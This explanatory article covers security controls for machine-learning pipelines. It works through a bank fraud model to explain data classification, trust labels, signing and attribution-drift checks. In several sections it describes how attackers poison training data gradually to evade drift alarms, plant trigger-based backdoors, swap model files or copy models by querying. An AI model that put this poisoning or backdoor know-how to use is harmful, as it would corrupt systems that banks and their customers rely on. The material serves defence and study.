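# Explainability and data classification as security controls in machine-learning operations

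## Machine-learning operations and the ways a model is tampered with or misused

Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, is the practice of building, releasing, retraining and monitoring machine-learning models through automated pipelines. It grew out of DevOps, in which software teams automate the testing and release of code. In MLOps, the product's behaviour depends not only on code but also on the model's weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has fitted to examples. A reviewer can read code line by line but cannot tell from reading a million weights how the model will handle an unusual input. Someone can also alter the model by changing the training examples, without touching any code.

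Security guidance for these pipelines includes two controls that bear on this problem. One is data classification, which means assigning data to levels that decide how an organisation must protect it. The term is easy to confuse with the machine-learning sense of "classification", which is sorting inputs into classes. A bank's fraud model classifies payments as fraudulent or legitimate, while the bank classifies data when it decides that its transaction records are Confidential and a public web page is not. "Label" is also ambiguous, because engineers use it for the correct answer attached to a training example and security staff use it for a mark such as Confidential. For the fraud model, "fraud flag" is a clearer name for the correct answer.

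The other control is explainability, the ability to say what made a model give an output, in terms a person can check. For a declined card payment, an explanation might consist of attributions, which are numbers that measure how much the amount, the hour and the merchant each contributed to the score. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* lists explainability tools among the indirect methods that security teams use when they cannot see a model's reasoning. The foundation acknowledges that current techniques have a limited ability to reveal behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a model.

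### A fraud model and its pipeline

Suppose a bank runs every card payment through a fraud model before approving it, an ordinary arrangement. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) separate predictive AI, which includes fraud models, from generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They judged that predictive systems still dominated industrial use as of March 2025.

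The bank trains its model on its own past transactions, a feed of merchant information bought from a partner company, and public data on merchants' reputations, such as reviews and complaints. It retrains the model every week because fraudsters change their habits.

*Landseer* (Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues, 2026) divides the machine-learning pipeline into four stages. OpenSSF divides it into nine, starting with planning and design, but the overall sequence is much the same.

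The first step is collection. Each week the bank gathers new records from the three sources and adds a fraud flag to each past payment, mostly based on customers' disputes, to produce a raw dataset. OpenSSF advises that later steps should never delete or replace the original data. Keeping it also lets the bank compare the data it received with the data used to train the model.

In the preparation stage, the pipeline removes duplicates, repairs missing values, joins the three sources and computes features, which are the model's inputs. Examples are the amount compared with the customer's usual spending and the merchant's reputation score. Many teams keep features in a central feature store so that the same definitions apply in training and in live use. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* gives the example of a fraud model and a credit-scoring model that use overlapping transaction features.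 Sharing features saves work, but a corrupted feature reaches every model that relies on it.

Training turns the features and fraud flags into weights. A configuration sets which algorithm to use, how long to train, and how many records to draw from each source. The configuration deserves as much protection as the data, since the same records with different settings give a different model. Training also produces logs of the run.

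The pipeline then tests the new model on payments kept out of training and computes measures such as recall (the share of actual frauds that the model catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that turn out to be fraud). If the results pass a set threshold, the model goes into a registry, a store of finished versions, together with its test results and its lineage, the record of which data, code and earlier models went into it. When a model behaves unexpectedly, an investigator can use the lineage to check whether a feature definition changed or a new batch of data came in.

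Release puts a registered model into live use. A careful team first sends it a small share of the traffic, watches the results, and goes back to the previous version if they get worse. In the serving stage, the model scores real payments, and the system logs the inputs, the score and the model version behind each decision. Monitoring staff and tools check those logs for falling accuracy, unusual patterns of use, and data drift, a shift in the inputs away from the training data.

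*ML Operations* describes several triggers for retraining, including a schedule, the arrival of new data and a fall in performance. The bank retrains on a schedule and so produces about fifty models a year. Few banks could review each one by hand, and OpenSSF says that rapid retraining generally limits manual security review and leaves the work to automated checks. The model's mistakes can also enter its training data. Payments that it approves this week become training examples next week, so a fraud that no customer notices enters the new dataset labelled as legitimate.

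### Tampering

Tampering is an unauthorised change to data, code, weights or configuration that alters what a model does. The fraud model can be tampered with at nearly every stage.

Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose a criminal group controls a small online shop and wants stolen-card payments there to be approved. Over some months it makes many small, undisputed purchases at the shop and posts glowing reviews of it. The purchases are recorded as legitimate in the transaction data, the reviews raise the shop's reputation score, and each week's model rates the shop as slightly less risky than the last one did. OpenSSF describes such gradual attacks, in which every injected record looks acceptable and the model skews over several retraining cycles without setting off drift alarms.

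The group did not break into the bank. It was entitled to buy things and write reviews but not to train the bank's model, so it is unclear whether its actions were "unauthorised". The sources also differ in how easily an outsider can write to them. Anyone can post a review, but adding purchases to the bank's records takes cards and money, and changing the partner's feed takes access to the partner. This difference is the reason for trust labels, which record how far the bank can rely on the origin and integrity of each source.

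An attacker can sometimes degrade a model without altering any records. In one of OpenSSF's examples, a pipeline draws equally on two validated sources, and someone, often an insider, edits the configuration so that 70 per cent of the data comes from the less carefully curated one. Each record is still acceptable on its own, so the standard checks may miss the change while the model gets worse. At the bank, the equivalent would be someone quietly increasing the weight of public reputation data. An attacker can also poison the test data so that a bad model passes its tests.

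A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The trigger for the fraud model might be a rare combination of amount and merchant category. The model approves any payment that contains the trigger, regardless of its other features, and performs as well as before on all other payments. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the held-out payments almost certainly contain no trigger, so recall and precision come out normal. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data, but OpenSSF also describes backdoors in training code, in the model's architecture, and in ready-made weights that a team downloads and adapts to its own task. Backdoors in downloaded weights can survive the later training.

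Other attackers replace the trained model rather than tamper with its training. In a model-swapping attack, someone with access to the registry substitutes an altered file for the approved one after the tests and before release. The bank's test results then apply to a model it isn't running. OpenSSF also considers a swap just before retraining. This matters when the new model starts from the old one's weights, because the altered weights look valid, training proceeds as usual, and the next official version inherits the change.

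### Misuse

Misuse is unauthorised use of a model or its data, including copying the model or extracting its training data. It can occur even when the model itself is sound.

Manipulated input, which researchers call evasion, is the most familiar case. For example, a thief with a stolen card splits a large purchase into amounts that resemble the cardholder's usual spending and spaces them out over a day. The model works as trained but gives the wrong answer. Evasion fits well enough under misuse because the thief only feeds the model deceptive inputs and changes nothing inside the bank, though some writers treat it as a separate category. OpenSSF adds a variant that targets the staff, in which an attacker repeatedly sets off drift alarms with odd but harmless inputs until people start to ignore them.

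Model copying (also "model theft" or "model extraction") can mean taking the model file, or sending the model many queries and training an imitation on the answers. If the bank let merchants query its fraud scores directly, a dishonest merchant could collect enough scores to build a rough replica. The bank would lose something it had paid to develop, but the greater harm may be that a thief with a good replica could test disguised payments on it until one was approved, then submit only that one to the real system.

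An attacker may also want information about the people in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker uses a model's outputs to infer whether a particular person's record was in that data. For the fraud model, a positive result would reveal that the person banks there, and an attack aimed at the flagged examples might reveal that the person had been a victim of fraud. In reconstruction, or model inversion, the attacker tries to recover the contents of the records. Vassilev and colleagues group both with model copying under privacy attacks, though copying usually harms the model's owner.

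One of these attacks can help with another. A stolen copy of a model makes evasion easier, and a swapped file may carry a backdoor. The attacks also leave traces in different places. A swap changes a file, gradual poisoning changes the data and then the model's behaviour, and copying a model by querying it shows up, if at all, in the serving logs.

### What a hash and a signature prove

Cryptographic hashing, a standard technique in software security, is a strong defence against file swapping and takes little computation. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given string. If the bank hashes the model at the end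 of testing and again just before release, matching strings show that the two files are identical.

A model's name does not guarantee which file will be downloaded. Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that cloud providers' catalogues and other code sometimes fetched deleted or transferred models by name alone, which attackers could exploit. A team can detect a changed file by checking the download against a hash it already trusts.

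Anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who can replace both the model and its stored hash can make the two match. OpenSSF therefore advises encrypting hashes or sending them by a separate channel. A digital signature deals with the problem more thoroughly. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that a holder of the secret key signed this exact file. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free set of signing tools, for models, but notes that signing only works if someone verifies the signatures and confirms that they come from an appropriate source.

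A verified signature protects a model file only from the moment of signing onwards. It does not show that the model is current, because last year's model still carries a valid signature. OpenSSF therefore recommends version control to stop anyone from reinstalling an old, vulnerable model. A signature also does not show that the model is good. If the criminal group's purchases have poisoned this week's dataset, the pipeline will train on them, hash the result and sign it, and every check will pass because the poisoning happened before the signing.

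OpenSSF suggests a way to extend the guarantee back to the test. The bank could run the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that outsiders cannot alter or inspect, and have it issue a signed statement linking the model, the test dataset and the score. The release system would then admit only models with a high enough score in their statement. That would stop an employee from misreporting a result, by mistake or on purpose. It would not expose a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test data, and OpenSSF acknowledges that the model stays as opaque as before.

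### Attackers with valid credentials

Hashes, signatures and access rules work best against outsiders. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences across the pipeline, cites research by X-Force Red, IBM's team for simulated attacks, in which attackers with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models and data on widely used commercial MLOps platforms, including Microsoft's and Google's. Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, attribute the problem partly to companies that often overlooked security in their hurry to adopt AI. Simulated attacks show that such tampering and theft are possible but not how often they happen. However, the attacker needs only a working login, which can be obtained through phishing or from a disgruntled employee.

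This changes which evidence is useful to the bank. Suppose an intruder uses a data scientist's account to add records to the merchant data. The access log shows a permitted user doing permitted work, and the following weekend the pipeline trains, tests and signs a new model as usual. If the intrusion is visible anywhere, it is in the records, which came from the wrong source, or in the model, which now relies on something it didn't use the week before. Data classification and lineage help detect the added records, and they also limit how much a single login can reach. Explainability is an attempt to detect the change in the model, though OpenSSF acknowledges its limits.

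## What official and industry guidance requires, and the reasoning behind it

Official and industry guidance is fairly definite about how to classify data but gives hardly any instructions for explaining models. Security agencies explicitly recommend data classification. Security guidance more often describes explainability as desirable than instructs companies to provide it, and some writers want it mainly to satisfy regulators. Most of this guidance is advice that private companies don't have to follow.

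### Data classification in the guidance

The US National Security Agency wrote the information sheet *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends ten practices, from tracking where data came from to erasing old drives. The fifth is to classify data by sensitivity and set encryption and access limits to match. A model's outputs should generally be classified at the same level as its inputs.

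The agencies describe the ten practices as recommendations for system owners. A bank that skips them breaks no rule, but a supervisor or a large customer might still ask why.

The fifth practice covers only the data's sensitivity. Other practices on the list, on reliable sources, hashes and signatures, address whether the data can be trusted. OpenSSF combines the two. It asks teams to label each source with a trust level, keep separate access controls for each level, and prevent cleaning jobs from accidentally mixing high-trust and low-trust data. Data from a low-trust source must be escalated for vetting.

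Public merchant reviews are the least sensitive of the fraud model's three data sources and also the least trustworthy. A bank that sorted its data by sensitivity alone would mark the reviews Public and give them its weakest protection, even though they are the easiest way for an outsider to influence the model. OpenSSF admits that trust levels are hard to apply as datasets grow in size and variety, and it leaves much of the method to future work.

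NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI. The January 2026 outline (NIST, 2026) covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, and its two examples are predicting machine failures and screening job applicants. NIST assumes that the organisation has already rated its system as "moderate impact" under FIPS 199, a US federal standard for judging how much harm a security failure would do, and has put the matching controls in place. A form of classification therefore comes before the overlay. NIST has asked for comments on that assumption and plans to revisit it.

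NIST also proposes tagging personal data with the purposes for which the organisation may process it, restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and recording provenance. It suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity and letting its service account read only specific datasets.

Organisations are meant to tailor the overlay and apply it as needed, but it is still in development. NIST had planned to publish a draft for public comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, a quarter that ended in June. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the page listed no such draft, and the January outline was still the document available for predictive AI. The page is now titled NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The new title follows an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to write "Super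 Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents use the project's earlier name, COSAiS.

Binding duties come from law. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for securing machine-learning pipelines, names the EU's data-protection regulation (GDPR) and the US health-privacy law HIPAA as sources of strict rules on privacy and security. A bank with European customers must protect their personal data regardless of which security guidance it follows. It may well need to label that data, since it cannot protect personal data that it hasn't identified.

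### Explainability in the guidance

None of the ten practices in the NSA sheet concerns explaining a model's outputs. In the overlay outline, NIST describes eleven controls in some detail and names almost fifty more, and none of them is explainability. The closest are a principle of accountability and traceability, and an expanded impact analysis in which the organisation works out how a change to software, configuration or the data pipeline would affect the model's behaviour. This may change, because NIST says its list is incomplete and invites proposals for controls that SP 800-53 does not yet contain.

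OpenSSF is the exception. It argues that interpretability is more than a matter of transparency and calls it "a foundational requirement" for trust, threat detection and secure deployment. Yet its lists of security measures for each stage of the pipeline don't include explainability, while the data engineering list does include labelling data sources by trust level. The closest OpenSSF comes is Evidently, a monitoring tool that can track how important each feature is to a model. Its discussion of risk assessment even gives security and explainability as an example of two aims that an organisation may have to trade off.

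Zhang and colleagues recommend monitoring the stability of feature importance, among other signals, for signs of attack. For banks and other financial firms, however, they recommend more explainability "for regulatory compliance".

In the four documents, classification tends to appear as an explicit security control, while explainability appears more often as a general aim or a compliance matter. One of the four is an unfinished draft, and a larger sample could show a different pattern. The likely reason is that an auditor can check whether a dataset has a label and whether the access rules match it, but it is much less obvious how an auditor would check whether a model is explainable.

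### The argument for explainability as a security control

OpenSSF supplies most of the parts of an argument for explainability but doesn't set them out in order. One way to do so is this:

1. A model learns its behaviour from data, so someone who changes the data can change the behaviour.
2. Reviewers cannot see that behaviour in the code.
3. A signature proves that a file is unchanged, not that the data behind it was clean.
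4. Accuracy tests miss behaviour that only a rare trigger brings out.
5. Therefore someone has to inspect the model's reasons.

A model's behaviour comes from its data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the model's logic, as the NSA and its partners point out. They conclude that organisations should secure the data. If the data determines the behaviour, checking the data is a more direct remedy than inspecting the model.

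Data checks can also miss attacks, such as a criminal group making genuine purchases at its own shop. OpenSSF notes that in some applications an anomaly can be either a real event or the result of an attack, and that telling them apart takes a subject expert. A model's behavior also depends on more than its data. According to NIST, even a minor configuration change could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves.

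Code review generally cannot detect tampering with a machine-learning system, and automated review does no better. OpenSSF says that scanners may flag a dangerous file permission but won't flag a training script that fails to normalise its inputs or an inadequate evaluation script. A careful reviewer does have a chance of catching tampering in the code itself, such as a backdoor in the training script.

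The premise also assumes that nobody can read the model. OpenSSF says this about most models, particularly deep learning, but not all. An analyst can read a small decision tree or a points-based scorecard from top to bottom. A bank worried about hidden behaviour could choose one of these and do without explanation tools. The bank might catch less fraud, which it can check by testing the simpler model and a more complex one on the same past payments.

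A bank can start signing data before the model is finished. The NSA and its partners recommend signing a dataset when it arrives, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and recording all changes in an append-only ledger. They also suggest that buyers ask data suppliers to certify formally that the data contains nothing known to be compromised.

With all of this in place, the bank could trace a bad record to the person or company that supplied it, but it still could not tell whether the record was true when it arrived. A false review would have a valid signature from the moment the bank collected it. The agencies similarly acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed records of where a piece of media came from, help people judge authenticity but do not establish that the content is true.

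**Accuracy tests miss rare triggers.** Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one payment in ten million, and the bank tests each new model on a million payments. The probability that the test set contains no trigger is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90 per cent. Even if a trigger appears and makes the model miss one of 2,000 frauds in the test set, recall falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

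The bank could find a backdoor through better tests, without any explanation tool, but the tester would have to guess which features to vary. A tester could take a payment that the model rates as clear fraud and vary only the amount and the merchant category. With 100,000 possible amounts and 400 categories, there are 40 million combinations, which a model that needs a millisecond for each would score in about eleven hours. If one combination flips the verdict and its neighbours don't, the bank has found a backdoor. Adding the hour of the day and 200 countries raises the total to 192 billion combinations, or about six years of scoring on the same machine.

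**The argument concludes that someone must inspect the model's reasons.** Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the usual checks leave a gap, not that explanations fill it. On ordinary payments, a model with a backdoor relies on ordinary features, so its attributions look ordinary too. The strange attribution appears only on a payment that carries the trigger, which is the payment the testers couldn't find. The argument is therefore weak for backdoors, and the limits that OpenSSF concedes are not surprising.

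The argument is stronger for tampering that shifts the model's everyday behaviour. If the criminal group slowly teaches the model to rely on reputation scores, the average attribution of that feature will rise on ordinary payments. But the bank can also detect the change by scoring the same few thousand payments with an old model and a new one and looking at which scores moved. This comparison runs each model once per payment, so it takes less computation than the many attribution methods that run the model repeatedly for each one. Attributions would then help an investigator find the cause.

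In one situation, attributions may reveal a change that scores do not. Suppose older merchants usually have better reputations. A model could then switch from relying on a merchant's age to relying on its reputation and still give almost the same scores. Comparing scores on past payments would reveal little, although the model now depends on a number that anyone can raise by posting reviews. Attributions could reveal the switch if they are faithful, which is harder to achieve when features are correlated.

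On balance, the argument justifies asking for evidence of how a model behaves, in addition to file checks and overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that this evidence must always be an explanation. A bank that can afford either explanations or behavioural tests, but not both, should probably start with the tests.

### What the SecMLOps study proposed and measured

Zhang and colleagues provide some numbers on defending and testing a model's behaviour. Their framework, SecMLOps, divides security work among eight roles, from a business owner who sets policy to a dedicated security engineer who runs assessments and responds to incidents. They apply it to a system that detects pedestrians in street images for self-driving cars, and the policies they write for it are unusually specific:

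- Every deployed model has a signed record of its dataset versions, settings and training infrastructure, and both a data scientist and the security engineer approve each new version.
- The team keeps a "golden dataset" of verified clean samples, equal to at least 10 per cent of the training data, as a reference for detecting poisoning.
- If new data deviates from set limits, the pipeline quarantines it until a data engineer and the security engineer have reviewed it.
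- Before release, a model must keep at least 80 per cent of its baseline performance under attacks of a stated strength.

For the experiments, they used CityPersons, a public collection with 2,975 training images and 500 validation images from cities in Germany. They attacked the detector in three ways. The first was poisoning: with a probability of 10 per cent, they moved the marked centre of a pedestrian in the training data onto something else, such as a tree or a streetlight. The other two attacks altered images after training. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, works out for each pixel which direction of change would increase the model's error, then moves the pixel a small step ε in that direction:

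x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and ∇L is the gradient of the model's error. DeepFool, the third attack, searches for the smallest change to an image that flips the model's decision, then makes that change slightly larger.

Zhang and colleagues combined four defences against these. They pasted patches of different training images together, so that no single bad label had too much influence. They stopped training when the results on validation images no longer improved. They added attacked images to the training set, which is called adversarial training. They also used distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

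They measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, averaged over nine limits on the number of false alarms. The following results are for pedestrians who were reasonably large in the image and mostly visible.

| Attack | Miss rate without defences (%) | Miss rate with defences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 |
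| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 |

The defences lowered the miss rate by 9 to 39 percentage points under attack but raised it by 1.5 points otherwise. They also slowed the detector from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image, and security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory. In a separate comparison, stronger protection had larger drawbacks. The most heavily defended model needed 450 rounds of training and settled at a miss rate of 23.65 per cent, while the undefended model needed 290 rounds and settled at 11.3 per cent.

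These effects are large, but the table gives single values with no margin of error, and some of the other results look noisy. Without defences, for instance, the detector missed fewer small pedestrians under poisoning and FGSM together (38.9 per cent) than under FGSM alone (42.8 per cent). It is also unclear how much the full framework adds, since early stopping and adversarial training sometimes did as well or better on their own.

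The study is also only indirectly relevant to the two controls, because Zhang and colleagues tested neither data classification nor explainability. They proposed monitoring feature importance but set no threshold for it and did not measure whether this monitoring reveals an attack. None of their three attacks used a hidden trigger. They warn that settings tuned for pedestrians would be wrong for other uses. A bank can still copy the form of their robustness rule, in which a model passes or fails against an attack of known strength.

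It should not copy the rule's wording, because the rule does not define "performance". Under FGSM, the defended model finds roughly 85 per cent of pedestrians, against 90 per cent for the undefended model on clean images. That is 94 per cent of the baseline, a comfortable pass. But the miss rate rises by half, from 9.9 to 14.9 per cent, and a stricter reader could call that a failure.

### Turning the guidance into testable requirements

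Most of the guidance is looser than that. The NSA sheet tells organisations to "Categorize data using a classification system based on sensitivity and required protection measures." A bank could satisfy this with a policy document that has no effect on any pipeline. NIST's catalogue deliberately leaves blanks in some controls for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. The draft suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The draft also expects organisations to hold back models that miss their quality metrics, which can include acceptable levels of trust in the training data, but each organisation has to choose those levels.

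To be testable, a requirement needs an owner, a threshold that separates a pass from a failure, and records that someone else can check later. For data classification at the bank, it might read:

The training pipeline starts only if every input dataset has a sensitivity label and a trust label that its owner has confirmed in the past twelve months. Each source's share of the records must also be within two percentage points of the approved share.

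The head of data engineering would be responsible for the control, and a named owner for each source would set its labels. For every run, the bank would keep the dataset hashes, the labels and who set them, and the number of records from each source. It would also record any run that the pipeline refused. The second sentence of the requirement deals with an insider who quietly changes the mix of sources. Two points is only a starting value. Card spending jumps before Christmas, for example, so the bank should check how much the shares normally vary before settling on a figure.

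The bank can test this control once a quarter by having someone outside the team submit an unlabelled dataset and, separately, an altered mix of sources. If either run starts, the control has failed. Restricting the pipeline's service account to labelled datasets, along the lines NIST suggests, makes the check harder to bypass. These measures don't detect wrong labels, so a second person should also label a sample of datasets without seeing the existing labels, and the bank should record how often the two sets of labels differ.

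For explainability, a suitable starting point is the proposal by Zhang and colleagues to monitor the stability of feature importance. A change over time in which features a model relies on is called attribution drift, and a requirement about it might read:

> Before each release, the pipeline calculates the average size of each feature's attribution on a fixed set of 10,000 past payments. It does this for the new model, the model in use and a signed reference model. If a feature's share of the total differs by more than five percentage points between the new model and either of the others, the pipeline waits until the head of model validation has recorded a cause and approved the release.

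The reference model helps detect slow poisoning. An attacker who moves a feature's share by one point a week never triggers the comparison with last week's model, but triggers the comparison with the reference model in the sixth week. OpenSSF recommends keeping a signed reference model from the experimental stage so that a team can check whether automated training still produces similar behaviour. The bank will have to replace the reference model as fraud changes, and should require approval for each replacement because a poisoned model could otherwise become the new reference.

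The head of model validation should not report to the team that trains the model. This is harder in a small bank. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may have to merge their eight roles and that doing so weakens the separation of duties. The bank should keep the attributions, the method and software version that produced them, the hash of the 10,000 payments, and a written explanation of why the check stopped any release.

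The five-point threshold is also a guess, and the bank should replace it with a figure based on its own history. With fifty releases a year, a threshold that 4 per cent of normal weeks exceed would stop about two good models a year, which a validation team could probably handle. If it stopped one in five, people would soon start approving releases without checking them.

The bank can test the check by training a tampered copy of the model, for instance with too many public reviews or with several months of invented purchases at one shop, and seeing whether the check stops it. It should run the simpler comparison of scores on the same copy. If that comparison catches everything the attributions catch across several kinds of tampering, the bank can drop the attributions from the release check and keep them for investigations.

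## Classifying data and carrying the labels through the pipeline

The bank's rule that training starts only on labelled data works only if somebody gives each dataset the right labels and those labels survive while the pipeline joins, cleans and transforms the data. The NIST draft *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023) describes making labels "stick" to data as it moves, especially between organisations, as one of the largest challenges in the field.

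### From inventory to review

The work starts with an inventory. For the fraud model, this covers the three sources and everything the pipeline has made from them, such as the feature store, test sets, serving logs, old model files and the copies in data scientists' notebooks. Newhouse and colleagues distinguish between data that an organisation creates, discovers on its own systems, and imports. A bank that lists only the data its pipeline officially reads will miss much of the data it could discover on its systems.

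Each item then needs an owner. Newhouse and colleagues want business owners, who know what the data is for, to cooperate with compliance staff, who know the law, and technology owners, who run the systems. At the bank, the head of card operations could own the transactions, and the manager who signed the partner's contract could own the merchant feed. The public reviews have no obvious owner, since they may arrive only because a data scientist once wrote a script to collect them, so the bank has to appoint one.

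Data owners choose levels from a short list. The list can be too short, since an engineer can't tell from "sensitive" alone whether a table may go to a partner. More levels allow more specific rules but make each new dataset slower and more expensive to classify. Three levels of sensitivity and three of trust already give nine combinations, which is probably as many as people will use correctly.

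The pipeline should attach the labels at ingestion, when it is easiest to find out who made the data and when. Newhouse and colleagues advise organisations to reclassify imported data even if the sender has labelled it, because the sender may have made a mistake or followed different rules. They also recommend keeping the sender's label, with a prefix that shows its origin. The merchant feed might carry "partner:Restricted" next to the bank's own "Internal".

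The bank next writes handling rules, which specify who may read data at each level, whether the data needs encryption, and how long the bank keeps it. These rules belong in a separate document because they change more often than the levels do. If the bank adopts a new encryption standard, it can then edit one rule instead of relabelling thousands of tables.

Automated checks enforce the rules. Before each job, the pipeline compares the labels on the data with the permissions of the account that runs the job. Afterwards, it compares the label on the output with its intended storage location. If either comparison shows a mismatch, the pipeline stops the job.

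The last step is to review the labels, both on a schedule and whenever the data changes. Suppose the partner adds a column with shop owners' home addresses. The feed was labeled Internal but now contains personal data that the bank would label Confidential. A pipeline that pauses on any unfamiliar column would catch the change before the addresses reached the feature store.

### Why a pipeline needs two labels

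NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) rates information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact of a failure in each is low if the adverse effect on the organisation or on individuals would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

People often reduce the three ratings to one. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199*, a short summary of the standard, uses the highest as the risk level for the whole system. This is reasonable for choosing a baseline of controls, but it hides why the data needs protection, which matters for the fraud model. The public reviews might rate low for confidentiality but moderate for integrity, and therefore moderate overall. A secret dataset that would do little harm if it were wrong could get the same overall rating, even though the bank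 has to protect it from unauthorized readers and the reviews from people who would falsify them.

A trust label records how far the bank can rely on the data, while an integrity rating measures how much harm the data would do if it were false. The bank should worry most about data with a high integrity rating and a low trust label.

Two sets of rules from the 1970s turn such labels into permissions. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula designed theirs to keep military secrets:

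- A program may read data only at or below its own sensitivity level.
- It may write data only at or above that level.

The restriction on writing stops a program that has read Confidential records from copying them into a Public file. Kenneth Biba turned both rules upside down to protect integrity:

- A program may read data only at or above its own trust level.
- It may write data only at or below that level.

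When a training job reads data, that data influences the model. The bank therefore uses Biba to control which data may shape its model, in addition to using Bell-LaPadula to control who may see the data. If a dataset is labeled Public and Low, its confidentiality label allows anyone to read it, but its low integrity label bars a high-trust training job from doing so.

Taken literally, Biba's rules would keep the reviews out of the fraud model altogether. The bank could drop the source and lose whatever accuracy the reviews add. It could vet the reviews and raise their label, as OpenSSF's escalation rule allows. Or it could treat every above-average reputation score as average, so that bad reviews count against a merchant but good ones don't count in its favour. The criminal group's glowing reviews would then achieve nothing. A dishonest merchant could still post bad reviews of a rival and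 get some of the rival's payments declined, though there is less to gain from that.

### Labels for the three sources

The fraud model's sources might start with these labels:

| Source | Sensitivity | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's transactions | Confidential | High for payment details, Medium for fraud flags |
| Partner's merchant feed | Internal | Medium |
| Public reputation data | Public | Low |

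The transactions need two trust labels because their columns have different origins. The bank's own systems record the amount and time of a payment, but the fraud flags mostly come from customers' disputes. A High label means only that a payment took place as recorded, so it also applies to the criminal group's real purchases at its own shop.

The merchant feed is labelled Internal because the contract restricts sharing, and Medium because the bank can hold its partner to account but can't see how the partner collects the data.

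The public data should start with a low label because anyone can post a review and because poisoning can be inexpensive. Joint guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes two ways to poison large web datasets. Many of these datasets consist of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain controls what later users download from it. Effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. An attacker can also edit a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, and one analysis found that this could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. The bank has a similar weakness if it collects reviews at the same hour every week. These figures are for huge general datasets, not merchant reviews, but a fake review may well cost less than a domain.

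The law may still restrict how the bank uses data labelled "public". Reviews often contain names, and *Personal data management in AI systems in practice*, a training text on EU data protection, warns that publishing personal data online does not amount to consent for its reuse. A sensitivity label measures the harm disclosure would cause, so the bank needs a separate tag for the purposes the law allows.

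### What derived data inherits

Most of the data in a pipeline comes from other data, so the bank needs a rule for passing labels on. The Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules imply one:

sensitivity of the result = highest sensitivity among the inputs

trust of the result = lowest trust among the inputs

Applied strictly to the fraud model, the rule gives these labels:

| Derived item | Sensitivity | Trust |
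|---|---|---|
| Amount compared with the customer's usual spending | Confidential | High |
| Merchant's reputation score | Public | Low |
| Embedding of a customer's payment history | Confidential | High |
| Joined training table | Confidential | Low |
| Model weights | Confidential | Low |
| Fraud score | Confidential | Low |
| Serving log | Confidential | Low |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, a customer or some other item, computed so that similar items get similar numbers. It is useful only because it preserves information about the original, so even though it looks anonymous to a person, it should keep the original's classification level until someone has shown that an attacker can't recover anything harmful from it.

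The weights are Confidential because an attacker may be able to extract facts about customers from them. Their trust label depends on the training data, the code and any pretrained starting weights. If the starting weights are Low, the new model is Low too.

Under the rule from the NSA and its partners, outputs generally take the classification level of the inputs. This suits the fraud score, which draws on a customer's spending. The bank can't apply the rule literally to the decision, because the merchant has to learn whether the payment was approved. The bank can make an exception for single decisions, which reveal little to a merchant who already knows the other details of the payment. It should not extend the exception to bulk files of past decisions, which would help someone build a copy of the model. Explanations of the score are also outputs and need their own classification level.

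Engineers easily forget to classify logs because they think of them as a by-product. A serving log contains customers' payment data, so it needs the same classification as that data. The log accurately records what the model did, but the scores in it may still be unreliable as training data. The agencies ask organizations to verify new data and user feedback each time they enter a model, using the same security standards as for the original training data.

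The highest input level is only a minimum for the combined data, because two harmless datasets can reveal something sensitive when joined. For example, a list of shop visits without names could be matched with public posts by people who mention where they shopped. Someone must therefore be able to choose a higher level. In *Data Classification Practices*, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) demonstrated email software that treats an attachment's label as the lowest level the sender can choose for the message.

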